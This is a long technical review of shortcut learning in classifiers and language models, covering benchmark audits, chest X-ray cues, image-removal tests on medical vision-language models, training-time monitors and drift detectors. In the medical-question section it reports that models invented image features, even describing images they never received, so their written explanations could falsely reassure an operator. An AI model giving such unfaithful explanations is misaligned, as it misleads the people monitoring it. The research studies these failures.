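Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmark datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so only a few are fit to test robustness to shortcuts. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the datasets came from DomainBed and a second suite, WILDS, and the team also found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a collection of public comments from news sites. For future benchmarks, the researchers recommend natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break an old correlation without anyone planning it.

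Many shifts introduce a new kind of input without necessarily contradicting a shortcut. For example, when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches, a shortcut it learned from the photographs may still work. In *OoD Bench*, Ye (2022) distinguishes such shifts from those that change how a cue relates to the label, and notes that research had concentrated on new kinds of input.

Coloured digits are the standard example of a test that reverses the link between shortcut and label. In one version, colour goes with the label in two domains (+90% and +80%) and against it in a third (−90%). *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the usual training methods reach high accuracy in the first two domains and poor accuracy in the third. Adding another domain with the usual link left the gap wide, but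 adding one with the link reversed (−80%) brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. A benchmark can therefore become less demanding if its training domains already contain enough examples that contradict the shortcut.

### Reversals inside an average

A shortcut can also help models on some examples in a test set and hurt them on others. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such mixtures with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

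One dataset has wildlife camera photographs from three locations for training and a fourth for testing. Across all photographs from the fourth location, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.89, but on a selection of 1,000 of them, about 16%, it was −0.77. The selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining photographs resembled the training data, for example bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

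The chest X-ray result was larger. The researchers trained models on four collections of scans to separate those with any listed condition from those with none, then tested the models on a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 scans, or 77% of the test set. The following table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

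| Test set | Task | Examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | any condition or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | five kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita | ten kinds of animal | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

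A search through so many images might find a reversed subset by luck, so the researchers searched with one group of models and measured the correlation on another group. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone don't explain the reversal. The reversal weakened but remained when the two groups contained different types of network. These checks make it likely that new models trained on the same data would show the reversal on the same images, but they don't establish that it would appear on new images.

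A reversal also does not identify a shortcut. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how often support devices were visible, and in certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Any of these differences could be related to the cue, but the researchers did not remove a cue and check whether the answers changed.

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that perhaps nobody should call a correlation spurious if it holds over the whole of a natural dataset. They reply that large natural datasets can carry the same historical bias in training and test data, so a model can do well on average while the correlation harms some groups. For a monitor, the practical problem is that the average over a labelled test set can rise as models get worse on conflict cases, even when those cases are a large part of the set.

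The method is of little use to a hospital with one classifier, because it needs many models. The researchers trained up to 4,200 for a single dataset. They published the subsets, which other developers can use as ready-made tests.

### Chest X-rays and the marks of a hospital

In older work on chest X-rays, researchers could identify the cue the model used. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals comes from Zech and colleagues (2018), who tested how well such a model carries over from one hospital to another.

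A classifier can get a respectable score for detecting pneumonia by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals each provide 1,000 scans, and that pneumonia appears in 30% of the scans from the first and 2% of those from the second. A classifier could ignore the lungs and give every scan from the first hospital the same high score and every scan from the second the same low score. Of the 320 scans with pneumonia, 300 (94%) come from the first hospital. Of the 1,680 scans without it, 980 (58%) come from the second. The classifier's AUROC is the average of these two shares, 0.76.

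New scans from the same two hospitals would again give an AUROC of 0.76. If scans from a third hospital had none of the marks the classifier had learned, it would give them all the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The developers could have found the problem without a third hospital by computing the AUROC within each of the first two, which is also 0.5. The higher figure comes from pooling the two hospitals. A real classifier would use some information about the lungs as well as the hospital, so its AUROC within each hospital would fall only part of the way to 0.5.

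COVID-19 detectors had a similar weakness. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) cites work in which they performed much worse when researchers removed visual cues such as hospital tags. If a training set's COVID-19 scans come mostly from one hospital and its healthy scans from another, any visible trace of the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

A medical shortcut can also be a consequence of the diagnosis. Stanford HAI recounts a 2019 study in which a model learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A second hospital treats the condition the same way, so a test on its scans would probably reward the shortcut too. The patients the model would miss are those not yet diagnosed, who have the most to gain from the model. To expose the problem, a test would have to separately score patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube.

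### Medical questions with the image removed

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers often test them on multiple-choice medical questions, each with a short case description and one or more images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) edited such questions to find out what the models' scores depended on. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and took most of their questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

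The first edit removed the image and left the text. A second experiment did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said no one could answer without the image. In another, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a different option correct. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each edit for five of the models. It omits the sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, which scored low on the journal questions even with images.

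| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | 40 questions, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
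| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

The JAMA column is the weakest evidence of a shortcut, even though GPT-5 kept 96% of its accuracy there without seeing any images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text. A model that diagnoses a disease from the patient's history is using legitimate evidence. But the result does undermine JAMA scores as evidence that a model can read medical images.

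The 175 image-dependent questions are a fairer test. Their text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 was right on 37.7%, almost six standard errors above chance. If it guessed at random whenever it had no clue to the answer, it must have had one on about 22% of the questions. The clue may have been how common each diagnosis is, or some association between the question and its options. GPT-5 may also have memorized some answers, because many of the questions are publicly available online and could have been in its training data.

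GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions because it often refused to answer without an image. That is the lowest accuracy in that column, but a doctor would want the model to refuse. A test that removes evidence should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

To find the source of the clue, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell with each replacement, from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected, because unrelated options are easy to rule out when the picture is visible. The fall means that much of the model's success without the image depended on the original set of options. Memorised questions would explain this, but so would the test-taker's trick of picking the option most like the others, since question writers choose wrong options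 to resemble the right one.

In a variant, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose by about 5 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that the models treated the word as a weak wrong option and not as a chance to abstain. The size of the rise fits that conclusion, since ruling out one of five options raises the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to 25%. However, o3's accuracy fell by more than 3 points.

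The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. Without the image, reordering lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, or 10 questions out of 175, which the researchers interpret as reliance on the position of the answers. With the image, reordering raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%, or 8 questions, and they suggest that this may be chance. The two changes are nearly the same size, so the drop may be chance too. o4-mini's accuracy without the image did not change.

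A model that answers correctly without an image may still rely on the image when it has one, and use a text-based shortcut only as a last resort. The swapped images test this more directly, because the new picture supports a different answer while the text and options still favour whatever they favoured before. GPT-5 gave the new correct answer on 51.7% of these questions, compared with 83.3% on the originals.

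Some of that fall may have happened for reasons other than shortcuts, since Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret than the old ones. The accuracy figures also do not separate answers that kept the old diagnosis, which would indicate a shortcut, from other wrong answers. GPT-4o's rise of 5 points amounts to only two of the 40 questions, but the falls of 24 to 34 points in the other four models are too large to dismiss as noise.

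The models' written explanations did not reliably expose the problem. The researchers checked explanations by hand and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. In some cases, the model had received no image and described one anyway. An operator who monitored such a model through its explanations could be reassured by text that had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

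All of these scores come from models available in 2025. They cannot be carried over to later models, which may use images better or may have seen more of the questions.

### What a behavioural probe can establish

The image tests, the removal of hospital tags and the conflict pictures are all behavioural probes, and something other than a shortcut could explain each result.

| Edit | Result that suggests a shortcut | Another possible cause |
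|---|---|---|
| Remove the core evidence | Accuracy stays above chance | The rest of the input contains legitimate evidence |
| Remove the suspected shortcut | Accuracy falls | The edit damaged the input or made it unfamiliar |
| Reorder the answer options | Answers change | The model's answers vary from run to run |
| Make the cues conflict | Answers follow the shortcut | The core evidence in the new input is harder to read |

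Removing the core evidence tests whether other cues are sufficient for some answers, which they are if accuracy holds up without the image. Removing the shortcut tests whether the model was using it. A drop in accuracy without the hospital tag shows that the model was using the tag, provided that the edit did no other harm.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, separates a misleading cue from an unfamiliar one. The inputs are black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. In training, each digit has its own set of photographs, so the background alone identifies the digit. One test reuses these photographs but assigns each set to a digit at random, which breaks the shortcut while keeping the backgrounds familiar. Another test breaks the shortcut with photographs that were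 not used in training.

With four photographs per digit, a group of eight small networks that averaged their predictions scored 42.1% with reassigned backgrounds and 67.6% with new ones. Misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar ones did. A hospital that tested its classifier only with a new kind of token could therefore underestimate how far accuracy would fall if two hospitals exchanged their tokens.

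The thesis also measures how often the network predicts the digit that the background was paired with in training. This follow rate was close to 100% when there were very few photographs per digit. With eight photographs per digit, a single network had a follow rate of 26.9% and an accuracy of 71.3%, while the group of eight networks had a follow rate of 16.3% and an accuracy of 88.4%. The group's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some images must still have had a background that belonged to the correct digit. Even a network that ignored the background would then have had a follow rate above zero. The rate is easier to interpret if every test image has a background that belonged to a different digit.

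A network with a low follow rate may still use the background in other ways because, as Hidayat points out, the measure counts only answers that name the background's own digit. A background could make the network confuse two other digits without raising the rate. Accuracy on data with the original backgrounds was high throughout, so it did not show which networks would fail.

The larger limitation of all these methods is that someone has to think of the cue first. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* notes that most work on shortcuts assumes that a dataset contains just one. The waterbird pictures, the most widely used benchmark for the problem, test only whether a model relies on the background. A model could pass that test and still rely on a photographer's signature, so removing one cue gives developers evidence only about that cue.

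Some cues may have no name. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to see. The researchers also used other models to describe what set their selected images apart. The suggestions for one collection of everyday objects included "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers concluded that the descriptions were neither consistent nor robust. Searching for examples on which good models do badly can expose a failure even when nobody has named the cue, but building a probe for that failure still requires knowing what to edit.

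None of these studies repeated a probe on the same model at later dates, so they measure exposure but not how long before a failure a probe would give warning. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cannot replace repeated probes because they are different models, and neither comparison records when reliance began to change or whether a failure followed.

Repeating a probe would be simple, but the hospital would have to edit a fresh sample of recent scans each time, because a frozen classifier's score on a fixed set of edited scans never changes. It could then count how often removing the token changes the diagnosis, which requires no correct labels. A fixed set is enough for a model still in training.

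## Models monitored during training

Monin's coloured-pixel experiment is the most direct test of whether readings taken during training can warn of a shortcut, because it explicitly defines both a harm event and a warning period.

### Predicting a lasting gap

Monin's networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the upper left pixel of every training image revealed the label. The networks had two convolutional layers with three channels each and a hidden layer of four units. Training lasted up to 12,000 steps of 50 images each, or ten passes through the data. After every step, Monin measured accuracy separately on digit images with and without the pixel.

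The harm event is the first step where the two accuracies differ by more than 5 percentage points, provided they also do so in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. It marks the start of a gap, which can come well before the network fails on images without the pixel. Monin stopped a run early only when accuracy with the pixel was above 99% and the gap had exceeded 45 points for 100 consecutive steps, by which point the network was close to guessing on images without the pixel.

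The monitor uses nine statistics from training, none of which requires images without the pixel:

- the loss and accuracy on the current batch of 50 images
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
- the change in the weights since the previous step and since the start
- the mean confidence, the mean confidence on correct answers, and the mean entropy of the predictions.

For each statistic, the monitor takes the current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope over the latest 100 steps. The resulting 36 numbers form a vector x(t). Logistic regression turns them into a probability,

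p(t) = σ(w · x(t) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p(t) estimates the chance that the harm event will occur within the next 200 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when p(t) exceeds 0.5. Monin fitted the weights w and the constant b on earlier runs in which the time of the gap was known. Two hundred steps are a sixth of one pass through the data, so even a correct alarm gives only a short warning.

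Monin tested the predictor on runs not used to fit it. The test sets contained equal numbers of windows from the last 200 steps before a gap and from earlier in the same runs, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of windows the predictor classified correctly.

| Inputs to the predictor | 114 held-out runs | 28 new runs | 88 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine statistics, all four summaries | 74 | 72 | 71 |
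| All nine, mean only | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| All nine, current value only | 63 | 61 | 63 |
| Without loss and accuracy | 71 | 69 | 67 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66 | 67 | 64 |
| Weights and gradients only | 65 | 63 | 67 |

A predictor given only the training step number scored 50%, so the full predictor had not simply learned when gaps tend to open. Removing the loss and accuracy from its inputs lowered the full predictor's score by 3 or 4 points. Monin acknowledges that some of the same information probably remained, because confidence and entropy come from the same predicted probabilities as the loss.

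The recent history mattered most for false alarms. In runs where no lasting gap opened, the full predictor flagged about 3% of the windows, compared with 9% to 13% when it used only the means and 75% to 82% when it used only the current values. Noise partly explains the high rate with current values, because the accuracy on one batch of 50 images can have a standard error of 7 percentage points, while the average over 100 batches has at most 0.7. But noise alone would not push the rate so far above 50%, so at any single moment a healthy run must usually have looked much like a run that was about to develop a gap.

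### How often such an alarm would be right

The 74% score comes from test sets in which half of the windows precede a gap. That proportion would be much lower in a real training run, and so would the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose a developer trains two networks. One develops a gap at step 1,000, and the other stays healthy for all 12,000 steps. The first run has 900 complete windows, of which 200 fall in the warning period. Monin doesn't give separate error rates for warning-period windows and earlier ones, but several combinations of rates would produce a score of 74%. If the predictor were right on 74% of each kind, it would raise 148 correct alarms and 182 false ones in the first run. If it raised false alarms in only 3% of the earlier windows, as it did in healthy runs, it would have to flag 51% of the warning-period windows to score 74%, giving 102 correct alarms and 21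 false ones.

The healthy run has about 11,700 windows, so false alarms on 3% of them would add about 350 to the total. Under either assumption, only about 22% of all alarms would be correct.

The false-alarm rate of 3% is per window, but a developer would probably act on the first alarm in a run, so the relevant figure is the share of healthy runs with any alarm. A 3% rate could mean one long alarm in a few runs or brief alarms in nearly every run. The rate also comes from only 84 healthy runs in the main group and 6 and 10 in the other two. Monin leaves the design of a usable alarm, with acceptable warning times and error rates, to later work.

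The predictor's score also fell, from 74% to 58%, when Monin applied it without refitting to 49 runs of a different type of network, one with two fully connected hidden layers. A version that used only weights and gradients fell from 65% to 38%, worse than guessing. The size of weights and gradients depends on how a network is built, so a value that precedes a gap in one design may be normal in another.

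The version that used only confidence and entropy, which have the same meaning in both designs, scored 65% on the new networks and 66% on the old ones. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it is uncertain because windows from the same run overlap almost completely. The effective sample is therefore 49 runs, and the standard error could be as large as 7 points. All 49 runs developed a gap, so the false alarm rate for the new design can't be estimated from them.

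In the worked example, the classifier was frozen and its inputs looked the same, so its confidence gave no warning. Monin's networks were still changing, and their confidence changed with them.

The choice of runs further limits the claim. Monin kept only runs with at least 500 steps before the gap, enough for one window of 100 steps, 200 steps in the warning period and 200 earlier ones for comparison. Monin does not report how many runs this excluded. Gaps that open sooner may well be typical outside this experiment, because gradient starvation favours a simple and reliable cue from the start of training. The experiment supports the claim that when a gap takes at least 500 steps to open, the training statistics often change before it does.

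Fitting the predictor also required runs with a known shortcut, but a developer who knows the shortcut can remove it from some images and measure the gap directly. The method would be more useful if a predictor fitted on one shortcut could warn of another that nobody had identified, which Monin names as a next step. Most real shortcuts also match the label imperfectly, and the experiments do not cover these.

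### Cues learned in the first epoch

Some earlier monitors look for the fast cases that Monin excluded. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that the early layers of a network tend to learn easy features, and learn them first. If many inputs in a difficult task need only the early layers, the network may have found a shortcut.

They measure this with prediction depth. At each layer, they compare an input's activations with those of training examples and predict the label most common among the nearest ones. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction no longer changes, and it is low for easy inputs.

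To test whether ease determines which cue a network uses, the researchers stacked two pictures in one image, much like the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues. The top picture was the shortcut and the bottom one was the core feature. Both always matched the label during training. The researchers then blanked out the top picture. The table gives each picture's mean prediction depth in brackets and the accuracy in percent.

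| Shortcut (top) | Core feature (bottom) | Both pictures present | Top picture blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.95 | 50.8 |

With the harder shortcut, the network relied on the clothing. With the easier one, it could only guess once the digit was removed, although its accuracy with the digit present was slightly higher than with the harder shortcut. Two other pairs of datasets gave similar results, except that in one pair, accuracy without the easy shortcut averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

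The researchers also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the chest tube, or drain, is again a possible shortcut. After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the network already reached its final answer at layer 4 or layer 40 for many scans. These two peaks in the number of scans hardly changed during the rest of training, while a third at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder scans. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. Both comparisons used the same healthy patients.

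A developer could therefore have become suspicious after one epoch. But Murali and colleagues did not test whether the signal appeared before a failure, and the gap between patients with and without drains may have opened just as early. The result is better described as early detection of a shortcut than as a warning before harm.

A low depth is also normal for an easy task. The researchers suggest being suspicious when a network's early layers solve a task that people find hard, but someone must then judge how hard the task should be. They set no alarm threshold, so the method has no false alarm rate to compare with Monin's.

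*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) measures the mutual information between a network's input and its internal representation, which is how much the representation reveals about the input. A network that needs only a small patch of an image to find the answer can discard the rest, so its mutual information should fall.

In one paper, networks learned to separate odd from even digits after a white patch was added to every even digit in the training set. Mutual information rose at first and then dropped sharply. The loss on digits without patches began to rise after the drop had started. The drop therefore came first, as a warning must, but the paper shows only the two curves and gives no alarm threshold or lead time.

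The signal was much weaker when only some of the even digits had a patch. Mutual information still settled at a lower level the more reliable the patch was, but it fell less clearly during training. To recognise a low level, a developer would have to compare it with training on data that lack the shortcut, which developers usually don't have. Adnan and colleagues could also compute mutual information only for infinitely wide networks, a theoretical limit for which good estimates exist.

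### Attributions to a planted token

Prediction depth and mutual information can suggest that a network has found an easy cue, but attributions can identify the cue. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attributions while fine-tuning two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

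Dhayalkar computed an attribution for each token (word fragment) after each of five epochs, using the same 500 validation texts every time, so that any change in the scores came from the weights. The scores for each text add up to 1. For a text x, the attribution drift at epoch t is

d_t(x) = 1 − ρ(E_t(x), E_(t−1)(x)),

where E_t(x) is the list of scores and ρ is the rank correlation between two lists. Drift is zero if the tokens keep the same order of importance. Averaging over the texts gives one value, D_t, per epoch.

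The paper proposes as its signal the first epoch t at which the mean of D_t and D_(t+1) is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. Dhayalkar calls this the reasoning stabilization point and found it at epoch 3 in every run. The rule itself explains why. Five epochs produce four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, the median is the mean of D₃ and D₄. The mean of D₂ and D₃ is above the median and the mean of D₃ and D₄ equals it, so the rule returns epoch 3 for any steadily falling curve, whatever the model has learned.

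In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a shortcut by starting 80% of the training texts with an invented token that revealed the label. The token's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. The stabilization point was epoch 3 with or without the shortcut, so it did not distinguish the two groups of models.

Dhayalkar did not measure when any model failed, and the models hardly failed. The validation texts did not contain the invented token, so they tested the models without the shortcut. The best accuracy in each setting was 84.6% to 90.6%, only 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than after training on unaltered texts. The models could still use the rest of the text, probably because a fifth of the training examples had no token. Texts with the wrong token might have exposed the models' weakness, but the experiment included none.

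The attribution share is still useful evidence of reliance, although computing it requires knowing which token to watch. Drift is harder to interpret because it measures change, so a model that gives the shortcut the same large weight in every epoch has low drift. A developer who took low drift as a good sign would choose that model.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, also tracked a known shortcut, but in the activations. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B and, after each tenth of training, fitted two linear probes at every layer, one to recover the correct label and one to recover the shortcut. The monitor is the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' weights. A value near zero means that the model stores the label and the shortcut in separate directions, and a higher value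 means that they overlap.

In one experiment, negative film reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of training examples followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the pattern. The overlap rose early and stayed high. The overlap also rose in another task, where the shortcut was the number of words two sentences share. Llama scored about 15 points lower on that task without the shortcut than with it.

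A third shortcut was a prefix that named one speaker for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The probes could easily recover the prefix, but the overlap stayed low. Singh treats this as a control case in which the shortcut did limited harm. That description is reasonable for Gemma, which lost about 15 points when the prefix was missing, but Llama lost about 30, twice as much as in the shared-words task. An alarm based on overlap would have missed this failure. Singh used one random seed throughout and compared the amount of overlap with the size of the gap, rather than measuring how long one precedes the other.

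### Language models trained on their own text

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) compared when an internal signal changed with when the model failed, but the experiment involved no shortcut. If developers repeatedly train a language model on text that its previous version wrote, its output becomes less varied and its quality eventually collapses. This happens because the training data get worse, not because a cue stops matching a label. The experiment is relevant to monitoring because it tests whether an internal quantity can change before a standard score does.

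Zhang trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and raised the planned share of model-written text from zero to 100% over four generations. The standard score was perplexity on real text, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The internal quantity was the mean entropy of the model's predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts. The alarm was the first generation in which entropy fell below half its starting value. The harm event was the first generation in which perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered.

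Zhang reports that the alarm preceded the collapse in all 5 runs. The median alarm came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6.

The published quartiles, 4 and 6 for the alarms and 6 and 6 for the collapses, do not quite fit this claim. With five runs, the usual ways of computing quartiles imply that at least one alarm came no earlier than its collapse, so "preceded" may include a tie. The alarm date was also somewhat flexible, because when entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used the earlier of two dates, one from entropy and one from changes in the model's internal representations.

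Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a larger language model, and published the values for each generation, so readers can try other thresholds. In the second condition below, 10% of the training text remained real.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
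| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real text, entropy falls below 1.74, half its starting value, in generation 4. Perplexity passes 115, five times its lowest value of 23.0, in generation 7. Entropy therefore crosses Zhang's threshold 3 generations before perplexity does.

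If harm is defined as perplexity reaching three times its lowest value, the entropy alarm's lead shrinks to 1 generation. At 1.5 times, or 34.5, the lead disappears, because perplexity jumps from 25.2 to 50.1 in the same generation as the alarm. Few developers would wait for perplexity to grow fivefold before calling a model damaged. Perplexity had also started to rise in generation 3, so watching for any increase would have given an earlier alarm than entropy did.

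Entropy gives a false alarm in the condition with 10% real text. It drops below half its starting value in generation 2, two generations earlier than in the model that collapses, but perplexity never rises more than 22% above its lowest value. Both measures have partly recovered by generation 10.

A more sensitive alarm, set to go off when entropy fell below three quarters of its starting value, would restore some of the warning time. It would go off in generation 3, one generation before perplexity passed 1.5 times its minimum. But it would also go off in a third condition, where Zhang reduced the share of model-written text as entropy fell, and perplexity stayed near 20. It is unclear whether that counts as a false alarm, because the reduction may have prevented a collapse.

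Zhang also tested how easily a damaged model could recover. The models from four generations of one TinyStories run each received brief extra training with 0.5% real text. Perplexity afterwards was 63.9 from generation 2, 57.3 from generation 4, 92.0 from generation 6 and 123.9 from generation 8. Zhang interprets this as the model losing its ability to recover before it visibly collapses. However, recovery was no worse from generation 4, when the median alarm came, than from generation 2. If that holds in other runs, an alarm at that point would still leave time to act.

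Using entropy to control the share of model-written text did not work better than a cautious fixed share. On TinyStories, the entropy-controlled method gave a final perplexity of 11.9, while keeping the share at 27% throughout gave 10.9. Zhang points out that the 27% was chosen in hindsight, because it was the average share the entropy-controlled method had used.

Two other papers from 2026 measure how far monitored signals lead representation collapse, in which a network's activations for different inputs become too similar. They did not test shortcuts either. *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) reports that an index based on the shape of the activations led drops in performance by about 4 to 5 epochs in two of three language models, while the relation was inconsistent in the third. These figures are the time shifts at which the index correlated best with later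 performance, so they do not measure the time from an alarm to a failure.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, compared a healthy image network with one that lacked a safeguard against collapse. A label-free ratio computed from the activations distinguished the two networks at epoch 2, whereas the accuracy of clusters formed from the activations did not until epoch 10. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards. In another run, with smaller training batches, the ratio diverged from the healthy network's just as early, but that network ended with a higher cluster accuracy than the healthy one, about 70% compared with 55%.

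## Drift alarms on chest X-ray classifiers

Training statistics like Monin's are unavailable for a frozen classifier in use at a hospital. If labels are missing too, the hospital can use drift detectors, which compare recent scans, activations or predictions with earlier ones.

### Comparing two windows of scans

A scan of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 values, too many to compare directly using a few hundred scans, so a detector first reduces each scan to a short vector. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to do this, such as compressing the image or using the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each category.

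The detector then measures the distance between a reference window of vectors x₁, …, xₘ and a recent window y₁, …, yₙ. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes the average similarity of pairs within each window, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs that span the windows:

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ κ(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ κ(xᵢ, yⱼ).

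The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. The function κ measures similarity and is commonly κ(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If both windows come from the same source, a scan resembles those in the other window as much as those in its own, and MMD² is close to zero.

To decide whether an MMD² value is too large to be chance, the detector pools the two windows, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². It repeats this many times, for example 999. If b of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. The usual threshold for an alarm is p < 0.05.

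When the tokens in the worked example stop predicting pneumonia, only their agreement with the shadows changes, so MMD computed on either cue alone is zero. But if the vector contains both cues, coded as 0 or 1, and σ = 1, the expected MMD² is about 0.05. A detector can therefore detect this change if its vectors preserve both cues.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in images of digits and small photographs. Their best method compared the classifier's output probabilities one category at a time. It detected 19% of the shifts when given 10 images, 51% when given 200 and 79% when given 10,000.

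Some of the shifts it detected were harmless. In one test, the classifier was trained on images of 100 objects from one range of viewing angles and tested on images from the opposite side. The detectors clearly separated the two sets, but accuracy did not fall. They even detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

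### COVID-19 in a hospital's scans

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on a real rather than simulated change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario, Canada. They had tuned their classifier on scans from 2016, so the 14 findings it detected did not include COVID-19.

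They compared three detectors, all using MMD. The first reduced each scan to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The second used the classifier's 14 output probabilities, and the third joined the two sets of numbers. For the COVID-19 test, they drew 500 scans from each of two 30-day periods, with 30 days between them, and moved both periods forward through the years.

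The combined detector raised an alarm after the first wave arrived and again after it ended, both times with a delay. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. Moving the reference period forward caused the second alarm, since scans from after the wave differ from scans taken during it. A moving reference may also miss slow drift, which the experiment did not test, because two periods a month apart may never differ much, although both differ greatly from the training data.

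The delay may be partly due to a lack of patients. Public health policy reduced the number of scans at the start of the pandemic, so the researchers lengthened the period until it contained 500 scans.

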